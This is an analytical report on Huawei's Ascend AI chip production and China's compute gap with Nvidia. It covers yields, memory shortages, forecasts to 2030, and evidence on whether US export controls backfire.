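Most forecasts focus on Huawei, which designs the Ascend line of AI chips and accounts for roughly 80 per cent of China's domestic AI compute. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, with the combined compute of 880,000 Nvidia H100s (880,000 H100e), while Nvidia would make 5.9 million chips totalling 23 million H100e. Huawei would therefore make about a quarter as many chips, each with about a seventh of the compute on average (0.59 H100e against 3.9). The total compute of Huawei's chips would be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at the upper end of Epoch AI's confidence interval. Including other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon, would raise the Chinese total to about 1.1 million H100e.

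### Why each chip is weaker

A chip's arithmetic speed depends largely on how many transistors it holds. SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes Huawei's logic dies. Its best mass-production process fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

The difference comes from lithography. The most advanced machines, which only ASML makes, print with extreme ultraviolet light, whose short wavelength can draw very fine lines in one pass. Export controls keep them out of China. SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet machines and prints a single layer in several passes, each slightly offset from the last. Every extra pass takes up machine time and adds a chance of error. Epoch AI expects China's own advanced machines to arrive only after 2030, which would hold SMIC to "5 nm-class" chips until then. (The nanometre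 figures are names for generations of process, and a lower number means a denser chip.)

Huawei could make up for lower density with bigger dies, but bigger dies fail more often. The share that work is called the yield. If defects fall at random across the silicon, then

Yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres. If 70 per cent of those work, the same defect rate would leave only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies working. Huawei seems to have designed around this. Its 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, has two dies of about 665 square millimetres, and the 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400. At the defect rate in the example, the yield would rise from about 18 to 35 per cent, and each wafer (the disc of silicon on which a fab prints its dies)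 would give more than three times as many finished chips. The cost is a weaker chip. The 950 counts as about 0.5 H100e and the 910C as 0.76.

Huawei can also add compute by putting more silicon in each package. In its published roadmap, it promised to quadruple performance between the 950 and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028. SMIC's next process increases density by only about 20 per cent, so most of the gain has to come from larger packages, and when one fails in assembly, everything inside it is lost. According to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), Huawei raised its target in September and now aims for a sevenfold gain over two generations, partly by designing for lower-precision arithmetic.

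Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack logic dies, which it calls LogicFolding. China can still import most of the bonding machines this needs, and Huawei has tried it on a phone chip. Stacking large AI dies is harder because both dies in a stack have to work, and larger dies are more likely to have defects. At the defect rate above, about half of two-die phone stacks would work, but only about 1 per cent of stacks made from 800-square-millimetre dies. The first stacked Ascend is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to ship stacked dies made on a much denser process.

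Epoch AI concludes that Huawei's individual chips will stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Nvidia's B300 is already nearly seven times as fast as Huawei's 950 in 4-bit arithmetic, and on that measure Nvidia's best chip should be about 17 times as fast as Huawei's best in 2027.

Huawei tries to compensate by connecting more chips together. Nvidia connects 72 chips in a rack so that each can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei's system for 2026 connects 8,192, but the links between distant chips are shared and slower, so performance depends on software keeping the heaviest traffic between nearby chips. Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best at connecting chips, but that there is too little evidence from real workloads to say how much of the gap with Nvidia this closes.

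### Why there are so few of them

SMIC's poor yields probably don't explain the small number of chips. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a SemiAnalysis report, puts SMIC's advanced capacity at about 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. A wafer holds roughly 140 dies of the Ascend 950's size. At a 35 per cent yield, about 49 would work, enough for some 25 chips. Making the roughly 1.1 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate would take about 3,600 wafers a month, or 6 per cent of SMIC's advanced capacity.

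The scarce part is HBM, which is made by stacking dies of ordinary computer memory (DRAM). China's main DRAM producer, CXMT, began making HBM in quantity only recently. Patel and colleagues cite the 2025 trade talks as evidence of the shortage. In those talks, China asked Washington to relax its limits on HBM but didn't ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

Huawei relied on foreign parts in 2024 and 2025. It used shell companies to obtain more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in breach of the controls. Chinese companies also bought about 13 million HBM stacks before the December 2024 restriction took full effect. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month between the rule's announcement and its enforcement.

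Epoch AI works out how much of this memory was left at the start of 2026:

- The stockpile was 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes, or 208 million gigabytes. If 80 per cent went to Huawei, it had about 166 million.
- Huawei's production since late 2024, about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, used up about 122 million, allowing for one package in five failing.
- The remaining 45 million gigabytes would supply about 280,000 more 910Cs.

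The 80 per cent share is a guess. At 90 per cent, Huawei could make another 130,000 chips from the stockpile. Epoch AI also assumes that HBM smuggled in 2025 left Huawei with enough for another 150,000 chips. It calls its smuggling figures highly speculative and bases them on unusual jumps in the monthly revenue of two Samsung distributors.

The table gives Epoch AI's breakdown of the 1.5 million chips. The last column is the number of chips in each group multiplied by the chip's rated speed, and its total is close to Epoch AI's own figure of 880,000.

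| Chip | Memory | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower Chinese memory, not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 870,000 |

Half the chips, the 950PRs, have no HBM. The 950PR reads its memory at 1.6 terabytes a second, half the speed of the older 910C. Huawei sells it for "prefill", the stage when a model processes the user's prompt, which needs a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic. The 950DT uses the same logic dies but has HBM, and is meant for training and for generating the answer.

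About 40 per cent of the compute in the table depends on foreign HBM, and 14 per cent comes from chips with Chinese HBM. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out during 2026. Huawei will then have to rely on HBM from CXMT, more smuggled HBM or slower memory.

### Forecasts through 2030

Epoch AI bases its forecast for the next two years on SemiAnalysis's estimates that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. It assumes that Huawei will get 65 to 75 per cent of the resulting HBM, plus everything from XMC, a smaller Chinese producer, and that a wafer takes five months to become a finished chip.

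On Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output stays at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028, when it reaches about 1 million H100e against nearly 100 million. The gap is the product of two ratios:

- 2026: Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, which makes a gap of about 200 times.
- 2028: Nvidia has 11 times as much HBM but gets 9 times as much compute from each gigabyte, which makes a gap of about 100 times.

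China's memory makers catch up quickly in this forecast, and SMIC's weaker dies then account for more of the gap. Relaxing the limits on HBM would therefore help Huawei less in 2028 than in 2026.

Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as its Chinese suppliers provided, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would rise to only about 11 million H100e, or 11 per cent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

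Epoch AI's estimate for 2030 is much rougher and rests on generous assumptions. It supposes that China processes 2 million DRAM wafers a month, well above the 1.4 million some analysts expect, and uses 30 per cent of them for HBM. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e that year, or 12 to 18 per cent of what Nvidia should make in 2028. Nvidia will presumably make more by 2030.

The 1 per cent forecast is best read as a floor, because it leaves out chips like the 950PR. If Huawei made 2 million such chips in 2028, each equivalent to one H100, its output would be about 3 per cent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI sees no sign of such chips in the memory specifications on Huawei's roadmap, but Huawei chose to make them in 2026, when HBM was short, and could do so again. CXMT could also convert its factories to HBM faster. It gives under 9 per cent of its wafers to HBM now, and SemiAnalysis's figures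 imply 20 per cent in 2028. If that share were 60 per cent instead, Huawei's output using Chinese HBM would triple, also to about 3 per cent of Nvidia's. Either change would matter a good deal to Chinese AI companies, but Huawei would still produce far less than Nvidia.

### Measuring by memory bandwidth

The gap is smaller when measured by memory bandwidth. Chips made with Chinese HBM have as much bandwidth as 0.3 million H100s in 2026, or 1.4 per cent of Nvidia's total, and as much as 2.8 million in 2028, or 3.2 per cent. By arithmetic speed, the same chips amount to about 0.5 per cent of Nvidia's total in 2026 and about 1 per cent in 2028.

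All the Ascend chips made in 2026, including those with foreign or slower memory, have about as much memory bandwidth as 1.15 million H100s. That is a little over 5 per cent of Nvidia's total, compared with under 4 per cent for arithmetic speed. The gap is smaller per dollar. Epoch AI guesses that Huawei's 950DT costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. The B300 has twice the memory bandwidth, so at those prices the two chips offer about the same bandwidth per dollar.

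Memory speed has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed across the industry, so being three or four years behind leaves Huawei with a smaller gap in memory speed. Forecasters who care mainly about serving users will therefore be more optimistic about Chinese chips than those who care about training the largest models, even if they agree on every production figure.

### What the pessimists and optimists assume

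In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025), McGuire reached much the same result as Epoch AI by a simpler method, multiplying assumed numbers of chips by the performance on each company's roadmap. His middle case assumed Huawei would make 400,000 chips in 2025, 1 million in 2026 and 2 million in 2027, and his "aggressive" case doubled each number. In the aggressive case, Huawei's compute was 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. In the middle case, it fell to 1 per cent by 2027.

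McGuire blames SMIC, which he says is stuck at 7 nm because of export controls. His forecast doesn't model memory, so on memory it is more generous to Huawei than Epoch AI's. Two million Ascend 950s in 2027 would be about 1 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI doesn't project that output with Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) until 2028.

Optimists expect China to overcome the obstacles sooner. *Escape Velocity* (2026), an essay from the technology consultancy Futurum, predicts that by 2028 further controls will no longer constrain Chinese AI. It assumes that SMIC will make 5 nm chips at a commercial yield by the end of 2027, without extreme ultraviolet machines, and that CXMT will produce HBM4, the newest generation of HBM, by 2028. As evidence, it cites the rise in Huawei's AI chip revenue from $340 million in the third quarter of 2023 to $4.73 billion in the last quarter of 2025, and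 roughly twentyfold growth in CXMT's revenue over a similar period.

Huawei's growth is weaker evidence of China's own chipmaking capacity than it looks, because much of the money came from chips with TSMC dies and Korean memory, which Huawei can't buy again. Futurum also wrote that CXMT was shipping the equivalent of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, in 2026. But Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* describes only trial production, with mass production possible in 2027. Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year* reported in November 2026 that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume.

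Still, Futurum's milestones are fairly close to Epoch AI's. Epoch AI also expects SMIC to reach 5 nm-class density, and thinks Huawei is counting on memory somewhere between HBM3E and HBM4 by late 2028. The forecasts differ more over what these milestones would achieve. By Epoch AI's figures, a 5 nm process increases density by only about a fifth, so SMIC could meet Futurum's date and Huawei would still be far behind Nvidia. Futurum accepts that China "will not match Blackwell" but says it doesn't need to, because its chips only have to be as good as the older Nvidia chips that most companies run.

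Chinese investment notes are more hopeful about memory. 中财网's *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026), on a Chinese investor news site, cites unnamed analysts who say several developers have found the 950DT suitable for training models with 10 to 40 trillion parameters. They expect its successor, the Ascend 960DT, to become the core Chinese chip for training. A second article, 中财网's *华为自研HBM突破封测瓶颈 昇腾产业链迎国产替代加速* (2026), says that Huawei's own HBM, made by bonding whole wafers together, avoids the need for advanced lithography. Notes like these help to sell shares in Huawei's suppliers. They also agree with the pessimists' main point for now, that production capacity rather than demand limits supplies of the 950DT.

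Huawei's own HBM is the largest unknown in Epoch AI's forecast. Downing reports that Huawei ships it without naming who makes it. If Huawei had a supplier that analysts haven't counted, Epoch AI's figures would be too low, but recent news suggests it doesn't. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* that Huawei presented the 960DT to prospective customers in early December and asked them to bring their own HBM, which it would have no reason to do if it had plenty of memory.

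| | Lithography | Memory | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire | SMIC stays at 7 nm | Not modelled | Huawei makes 1 to 2% of Nvidia's compute in 2027 |
| Epoch AI | 5 to 7 nm class until at least 2030 | HBM is the main limit until about 2028 | About 1% through 2028 on Chinese HBM |
| Futurum | 5 nm at commercial yield by end of 2027 | HBM4 from CXMT by 2028 | Controls stop mattering in 2028 |
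| Chinese analysts' notes | Wafer bonding reduces the need for it | Huawei's own HBM succeeds | The 960DT becomes China's main training chip |

Beijing's target for AI computing capacity is fairly modest. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026), an article on a small AI news site, reports that the industry ministry wants 9,800 exaflops (an exaflop is a thousand petaflops) by 2030, about six times the official figure for the end of 2025. If the ministry counts in 16-bit arithmetic, the target equals roughly 10 million H100e for the whole country, less than Huawei would make in 2030 alone in Epoch AI's generous scenario.

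### What Huawei's chips do in practice

The most demanding publicly known test of Huawei's Ascend chips came in 2025, when DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, tried to train its R2 model on them. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips. Epoch AI cites this as an example of the weakness of CANN, Huawei's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA software.

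Running models on Huawei's chips has gone much better. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend 950s, and said the system already handles substantial live traffic. Over two hours, the average request contained about 98,000 input tokens. Half of all requests got their first token within 277 milliseconds, and each user then received about 138 tokens a second.

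Those are good speeds, but caching reduced the chips' work. 科技日报's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026), from China's official Science and Technology Daily, reports that 97.2 per cent of the input came from a cache because DeepSeek had already processed it for an earlier request. The chips had to read only about 2,800 new tokens per request. It is normal to run chatbots and agents this way, and Nvidia's customers do it too, but the speeds can't be compared with tests on uncached prompts.

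DeepSeek also gave a revenue figure of 118 yuan (about $17) per chip per hour at off-peak prices, according to *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (叶, 2026). At Epoch AI's guess of $20,000 for a 950DT, a chip would bring in its purchase price in about seven weeks of such traffic, before electricity, staff and other costs. By that measure the chips are commercially useful, however they compare with Nvidia's. Zhong Xinlong, an analyst at the state-run CCID research institute, told the newspaper that Chinese chips needn't match foreign ones individually to enter mainstream use. He also said that moving routine work onto them could free the best chips for developing new models.

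The number of Huawei Ascend chips needed to replace one Nvidia chip depends on the task. In an investor meeting whose transcript leaked in July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said that its 16,000 Huawei chips were equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia chips. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, an analysis for an industry newsletter, finds this four-to-one ratio reasonable for running models. For training large models, he estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of eight to ten Ascends.

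Training on Chinese chips is nevertheless possible. Meituan, a food-delivery company, says it trained its 1.6-trillion-parameter model, LongCat 2.0, on more than 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham judges the claim technically feasible and thinks Meituan probably used Ascend 910Bs or similar chips, with a final run of about a month. LongCat uses only about 3 per cent of its parameters for each token, so the run needed far less compute than the model's size suggests. Meituan hasn't published how efficiently the chips ran.

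Cunningham estimates that a mostly domestic programme to train a model on the scale of Moonshot's Kimi K3, one of China's strongest, would need 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950-class chips for much of a year. China makes enough chips for a few such programmes, but they would compete with every other use of the chips. Hart reports that DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

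In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate the size of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on each building to work out how much heat it could shed, and so how much power its computers could draw. Coloured smears over the cooling fans showed that the blades were turning, which meant the building was in use. They assumed that Huawei had filled the racks with the chips it was selling about four months earlier.

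The estimate for Horinger is about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s (H100e). That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The 90 per cent range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, or about 3 to 12 per cent of Colossus 2. Of the other Chinese sites Epoch AI reviewed, only two were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

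Horinger is only one data centre, so it doesn't show China's total output, and China may prefer to spread its chips over more sites. But it is relevant to Huang's argument that China can use its plentiful energy to make up for weaker chips. Horinger already holds about 11 per cent of all the 910Cs sold by March 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that it will have 141,000 H100e in early 2028, an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now. China can supply the power, but it would need many more chips to use it.

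### How earlier forecasts turned out

Most forecasts of Huawei's 2025 output were too low. The later figures in the table are Epoch AI's estimates, because there is no audited count.

| Forecast | Predicted | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | 200,000 chips in 2025 | 800,000 |
| Huawei's reported target, mid-2025 | 400,000 in 2025 | 800,000 |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 in 2025 | 800,000 |
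| McGuire, December 2025 | 400,000 in 2025; 800,000 in the aggressive case | 800,000 |
| McGuire, December 2025 | 1 million in 2026; 2 million in the aggressive case | 1.5 million |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | Under 1 million in 2026 without more foreign HBM | 1.5 million, half of them without HBM |

Commerce's estimate was off by a factor of four, and the number McGuire called very aggressive for 2025 turned out to be about right. He credits SemiAnalysis with a forecast of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025. Patel and colleagues estimate that CXMT's memory could support 250,000 to 300,000 in 2026, so McGuire may have given the wrong year. The close match between SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI takes several inputs from SemiAnalysis.

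Patel and colleagues were wrong about 2026 because they dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models, and Huawei then used that memory in half its chips. They correctly expected memory to limit Huawei's chip production, and their figure for chips with Chinese HBM is close to Epoch AI's 240,000.

Predictions about the quality of Huawei's chips have been more accurate. McGuire pointed out that the 950 would be weaker than the 910C, and it is. In his aggressive case, Huawei would have 4 per cent of Nvidia's compute in 2026, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate. In his middle case, with half as many chips, it would have about 2 per cent, which now looks too low.

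Chinese chips still have much less memory bandwidth than Nvidia's, although one forecast said they could catch up by this generation. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (July 2025) doubted that China would overtake the West, but noted that the memory bandwidth of Chinese chips was growing by 24 per cent a year, against 13 per cent elsewhere. They wrote that the two could be equal by the next generation if that continued, though controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) might prevent it. In that next generation, Huawei's 950DT reads memory at 4 terabytes a second, while Nvidia's Rubin reads it at 22.

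These errors are a reason for some caution about current forecasts. Analysts have tended to underestimate how many chips Huawei can get made by one means or another, so the forecast of 1 million H100e in 2028 may well be too low. But those who expected Huawei to stay far behind Nvidia have been right so far.

### What would decide the dispute, and when

Several of the disputed figures will become visible over the next two years.

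| When | What to look for | Sign of continued shortage | Sign of approaching self-sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| By end of March 2027 | Launch of the Ascend 960DT | Customers must supply the HBM | Huawei ships it in volume with its own |
| First half of 2027 | Teardowns of the 950DT | Korean memory inside | Chinese memory inside |
| By end of 2027 | CXMT's HBM | Under 55,000 wafers a month, no mass production of HBM3E | Well over 55,000, with HBM3E in volume |
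| By end of 2027 | SMIC's 5 nm process | Small volumes or poor yield | Large AI dies in volume |
| Early 2028 | Satellite images of Horinger and its rivals | Largest sites near 150,000 H100e | Several sites above 500,000 |
| Early 2029 | Huawei's output in 2028 on Chinese HBM | About 1 million H100e | Over 5 million H100e |

The 960DT is the earliest test. When McGuire wrote, Huawei planned to release its first chip better than an H200 at the end of 2027, but it has since moved the date up to the first quarter of that year. According to the specifications in the Chinese investor notes, the chip would have about the same arithmetic speed as an H200 and twice the memory bandwidth. A launch on time would show that Huawei can design such a chip, but its ability to supply hundreds of thousands of them depends on memory. Its researchers will present a paper in February at ISSCC, a chip-design conference,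 which may include more detail on how they make their HBM.

Engineers have settled questions like this before by opening a chip to identify its parts. One such teardown found TSMC dies and Korean memory in the 910C. CXMT's shares began trading in mid-2026, so investors may also start to learn how much of its revenue comes from HBM. The monthly accounts of the two Samsung distributors can be used to check for smuggling.

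The last row of the table would do the most to settle the disagreement between Epoch AI and the optimists. Epoch AI says that, even at the extremes of its confidence intervals, Nvidia's output will be more than 20 times what Huawei makes with Chinese HBM. If Nvidia makes nearly 100 million H100e in 2028, Huawei would have to make more than about 5 million with Chinese HBM to prove the model wrong.

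Futurum claims that China will have enough chips, not that it will catch up, so the best evidence is how buyers behave. In September 2026, Shilov's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* reported that Huawei had put off selling its chips abroad. Huawei has since opened a 950DT cluster inside China for foreign customers, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), but the project cost only $150 million, enough for at most 7,500 chips. Cunningham says that DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to keep their Nvidia chips for their most important training runs. Futurum will have been right if, by the end of 2028, they train their best models on Ascends by choice and smugglers can no longer charge a premium for Nvidia's chips, even if Huawei's output is still a few per cent of Nvidia's.

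## Do the controls speed up China's own chip industry?

Many opponents of the controls believe they backfire. They argue that a Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia buys from Huawei, which gives Huawei customers, money and feedback it would otherwise lack. The feedback matters because engineers find many of the faults in a chip and its software by watching people use them. Nvidia also loses revenue that would have paid for research. Steinfeld adds in *Chips, China and Choke Points*, a 2025 article in a New York University law journal, that Chinese developers may go "in directions the United States may not be able to control".

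People use "backfire" for two claims. The weaker claim is that China's chip industry is bigger than it would have been without the controls. The stronger claim is that the industry is so much bigger that China ends up with more compute than it would have if the US had let Nvidia sell freely.

The stronger claim was probably false up to the end of 2025. If China had kept its pre-2022 share of American chip sales, it would have bought about 3.1 million H100e of American chips, slightly more than the 2.8 million it actually had from all sources. So China would have had more compute without the controls even if Huawei and its rivals had sold nothing, and they would surely have sold something.

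In 2026 the old share would equal about 4 million H100e, while all Chinese makers together will produce about 1.1 million. The stronger claim could therefore only be true of later years. But many opponents of the controls would have reason to object even if only the weaker claim is true, such as those who worry about Huawei's sales in Africa or about who makes the best chips in 2035.

### Growth after 2022 is weak evidence

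Chinese chip companies have grown fast under the controls. Revenue at Naura, which makes chipmaking equipment, rose from 6.05 billion yuan in 2020 to 27.14 billion in the first nine months of 2025, according to the business site Index.vn. Morgan Stanley found that, among 229 companies that listed on Shanghai's Star Market between 2022 and 2026, firms working on China's technological "chokepoints" had become much more prominent. TechRadar's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* presents this as an effect of the controls.

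But Beijing was already subsidising chips heavily before the controls. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* traces the goal of self-sufficiency to a 2006 government plan. A 2015 roadmap set targets for chipmaking equipment, including a 30 per cent Chinese share of 14 to 20 nm tools by 2025 and a Chinese extreme ultraviolet machine by 2030. Naura received $1.3 billion of state support in 2021, the year before the first broad controls. Beijing created the Star Market for home-grown technology firms in 2019.

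CSIS also collected the research spending of eight listed Chinese toolmakers. Spending grew very quickly from 2015, but growth slowed somewhat after 2021. If the October 2022 controls had set off a boom, growth should have sped up. CSIS says it can't determine the cause from its data. Chinese fabs were also stockpiling foreign machines in those years, which may have reduced their orders from Chinese suppliers for a while.

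China also came to dominate solar cells and electric cars without US export controls on either, and Tesla helped train the local electric-car suppliers. Those cases show that China can build an industry without a ban to spur it, but they are weaker evidence about chips, which are much harder to make.

### What economists have measured

To separate the effect of controls from that of subsidies, economists compare companies subject to a restriction with similar companies that are not. Most use the Entity List of restricted foreign organisations, because BIS has added Chinese ones to it on many different dates.

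The best-known study, from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, looks at American firms. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) compares American firms whose Chinese customers were put on the Entity List or two related lists with American firms of the same industry and size that sold to other Chinese customers. Macchiavelli, who called the controls a "self-inflicted wound", is a co-author.

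- Over about 20 days after a listing, the suppliers' shares did 2.5 per cent worse than the market would predict. That is $857 million for the average firm and about $130 billion for all 156.
- Over the next three years their revenue fell by 8.6 per cent and their workforce by 6.6 per cent relative to the comparison firms.
- They didn't find new customers at home or in allied countries. They also dropped many more Chinese customers that weren't on any list, probably for fear of breaking the rules by accident.

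These are averages across all industries, and the company accounts end in 2022, so the data barely overlap with the AI chip rules. The three-year figures also leave out 17 of the 156 firms, because investors reacted more strongly to a later listing than to the first. Leaving them out may make the losses look a little larger, but Crosignani and colleagues say including them gives similar, though noisier, results.

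On the Chinese side, they found that listed companies lost American suppliers and signed up Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed. Suppliers in other countries also sold more to these companies. This is direct evidence that restrictions send customers to Chinese firms, but a count of suppliers doesn't show whether the replacement parts were any good.

The strongest evidence for the weaker backfire claim comes from an older rule. In 2006 BIS drafted controls on 77 categories of goods with military uses, but it dropped 18 after public comment, before the rule took effect in 2007. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, compared Chinese firms that had imported the controlled goods with firms that had imported only goods in the 18 dropped categories. Imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5 per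 cent. The affected firms' research spending rose by 49 per cent and their patent applications by 41 per cent. Patents in the controlled technologies more than quadrupled among the Chinese companies that supplied these firms with controlled goods.

The comparison is good but imperfect, since BIS chose which goods to drop partly by how important they were to the military and how easily China could buy them elsewhere. Applying the result to AI chips is a bigger problem, because many of the 2007 goods were much easier to copy than a modern chip, and research spending and patents measure effort more than success.

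*Technological Decoupling?*, a 2024 World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, found the opposite for companies on the Entity List, whose patents fell by 9.9 per cent, or by 14.0 per cent after adjusting for how often other inventors cited them. The whole fall came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Chinese patents rose modestly in technologies that feed into the restricted ones and fell in technologies that depend on them.

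Other studies of the list also disagree with each other:

- Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, found that listing cut a company's revenue by 58 per cent, its workforce by 33 per cent and its assets by 36 per cent, but didn't on average push it towards insolvency. They couldn't see whether listed firms had moved business to new affiliates, so some of the 58 per cent may have changed names and carried on.
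- Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, matched listed firms with similar unlisted ones from 2015 to 2022 and found no increase in research spending.
- *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, which covers companies on China's stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022, reports that both research spending and patent applications rose. Albertson and colleagues cite several more papers with results like this.

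Some of the conflict probably comes from the samples, since publicly traded companies can raise money more easily than the private firms in the other datasets. Some may also come from using patent counts. Chinese local governments have long paid firms to file patents, so the raw count can rise without much new invention.

The studies of suppliers agree with each other much more. Crosignani and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Cao and colleagues all found that Chinese firms upstream of a restricted company gained business or patented more. So a restriction most likely hurts the company that loses its American inputs and helps the Chinese companies that can sell it a substitute. Both effects apply to Huawei, which lost TSMC's dies and Korean memory but gained customers who could no longer buy Nvidia's best chips.

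No study here isolates the effect of the October 2022 chip rules. Doing so would be hard because the rules applied to every buyer in China at once, leaving no similar Chinese companies outside them to compare with.

### Chip controls and equipment controls

Chip controls raise demand for Chinese chips and equipment controls limit their supply, and output can't exceed the smaller of the two.

Huawei can't get enough chips made to meet demand, mainly because it is short of memory. Extra demand from customers who can't buy Nvidia's chips therefore adds few chips now, but it gives Huawei higher prices and more feedback, which should help it later. IFP likewise argues that the proposed sales of Nvidia's B30A couldn't take much business from companies that already sell all they can make. Chip controls would backfire much more if Chinese fabs could buy any machine they wanted, so the case for chip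 controls depends partly on the equipment controls working.

Controls on chipmaking equipment can also backfire by helping Chinese toolmakers. An essay in the policy journal American Affairs argues that Chinese fabs compete on quality and, without American controls, would have stayed reluctant to use inferior Chinese tools. It says the October 2022 controls added "rocket fuel" to Chinese toolmakers' efforts to get into the leading fabs. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, attributes the toolmakers' gains to both the controls and a state investment fund, whose third phase is expected to invest more than $47 billion.

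Chinese toolmakers are now winning orders that used to go abroad. Charles Shi, an analyst at Needham quoted by Tom's Hardware, says they are undercutting each other for business at fabs that foreign companies used to supply, which is reducing their profit margins. They started from a low base, supplying 9.6 per cent of the equipment that customers in China bought in 2023 by CSIS's count, or 15 per cent according to the research firm Bernstein. Almost all of what they supplied was for older kinds of chip.

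The 2022 equipment rules also made those tools harder to build by restricting Chinese toolmakers' access to American components and experts. This may be why their research spending grew more slowly after 2021. Joanne Chiang of the market research firm TrendForce told Electronics360, an engineering news site, that the controls still hold back advanced chipmaking in China, and that she expects steady improvement over five years rather than a sudden leap.

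The evidence supports treating the two kinds of control differently, mostly because of timing. Equipment controls are slow to backfire, since Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030. The effect may also be harder to reverse, because a fab that has spent a year tuning its production line to a Chinese tool has little reason to switch back. Someone who thinks the next three years will be decisive can mostly ignore this risk, but it matters for anyone planning for 2035.

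CSIS has published papers on both sides of this question. *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that the controls are "inadvertently catalyzing" a more unified and urgent push for self-sufficiency. *The True Impact* accepts that the controls increased the desire for Chinese equipment, but points out that speeding up its development takes more than desire.

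### Would chip sales keep China dependent?

Huang proposes instead to keep selling to China, so that its developers go on using Nvidia's software. This would require Beijing to let them buy, and Beijing has mostly held back purchases since Washington began to allow sales.

The first case was the H20, which the United States decided to license in the summer of 2025. Within weeks, Chinese regulators moved against it, and they banned purchases of the H20 and another reduced-performance Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. In October 2025, IFP predicted that the restrictions would be short-lived or would shrink because Huawei couldn't meet demand.

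IFP was partly right. In July 2026, with the H200 on offer, Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reports that each company had to say how many it wanted and why, and that the total might stay below 200,000. *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) puts this at less than half of what the companies had asked for. The first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) adds that most of each company's American-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland.

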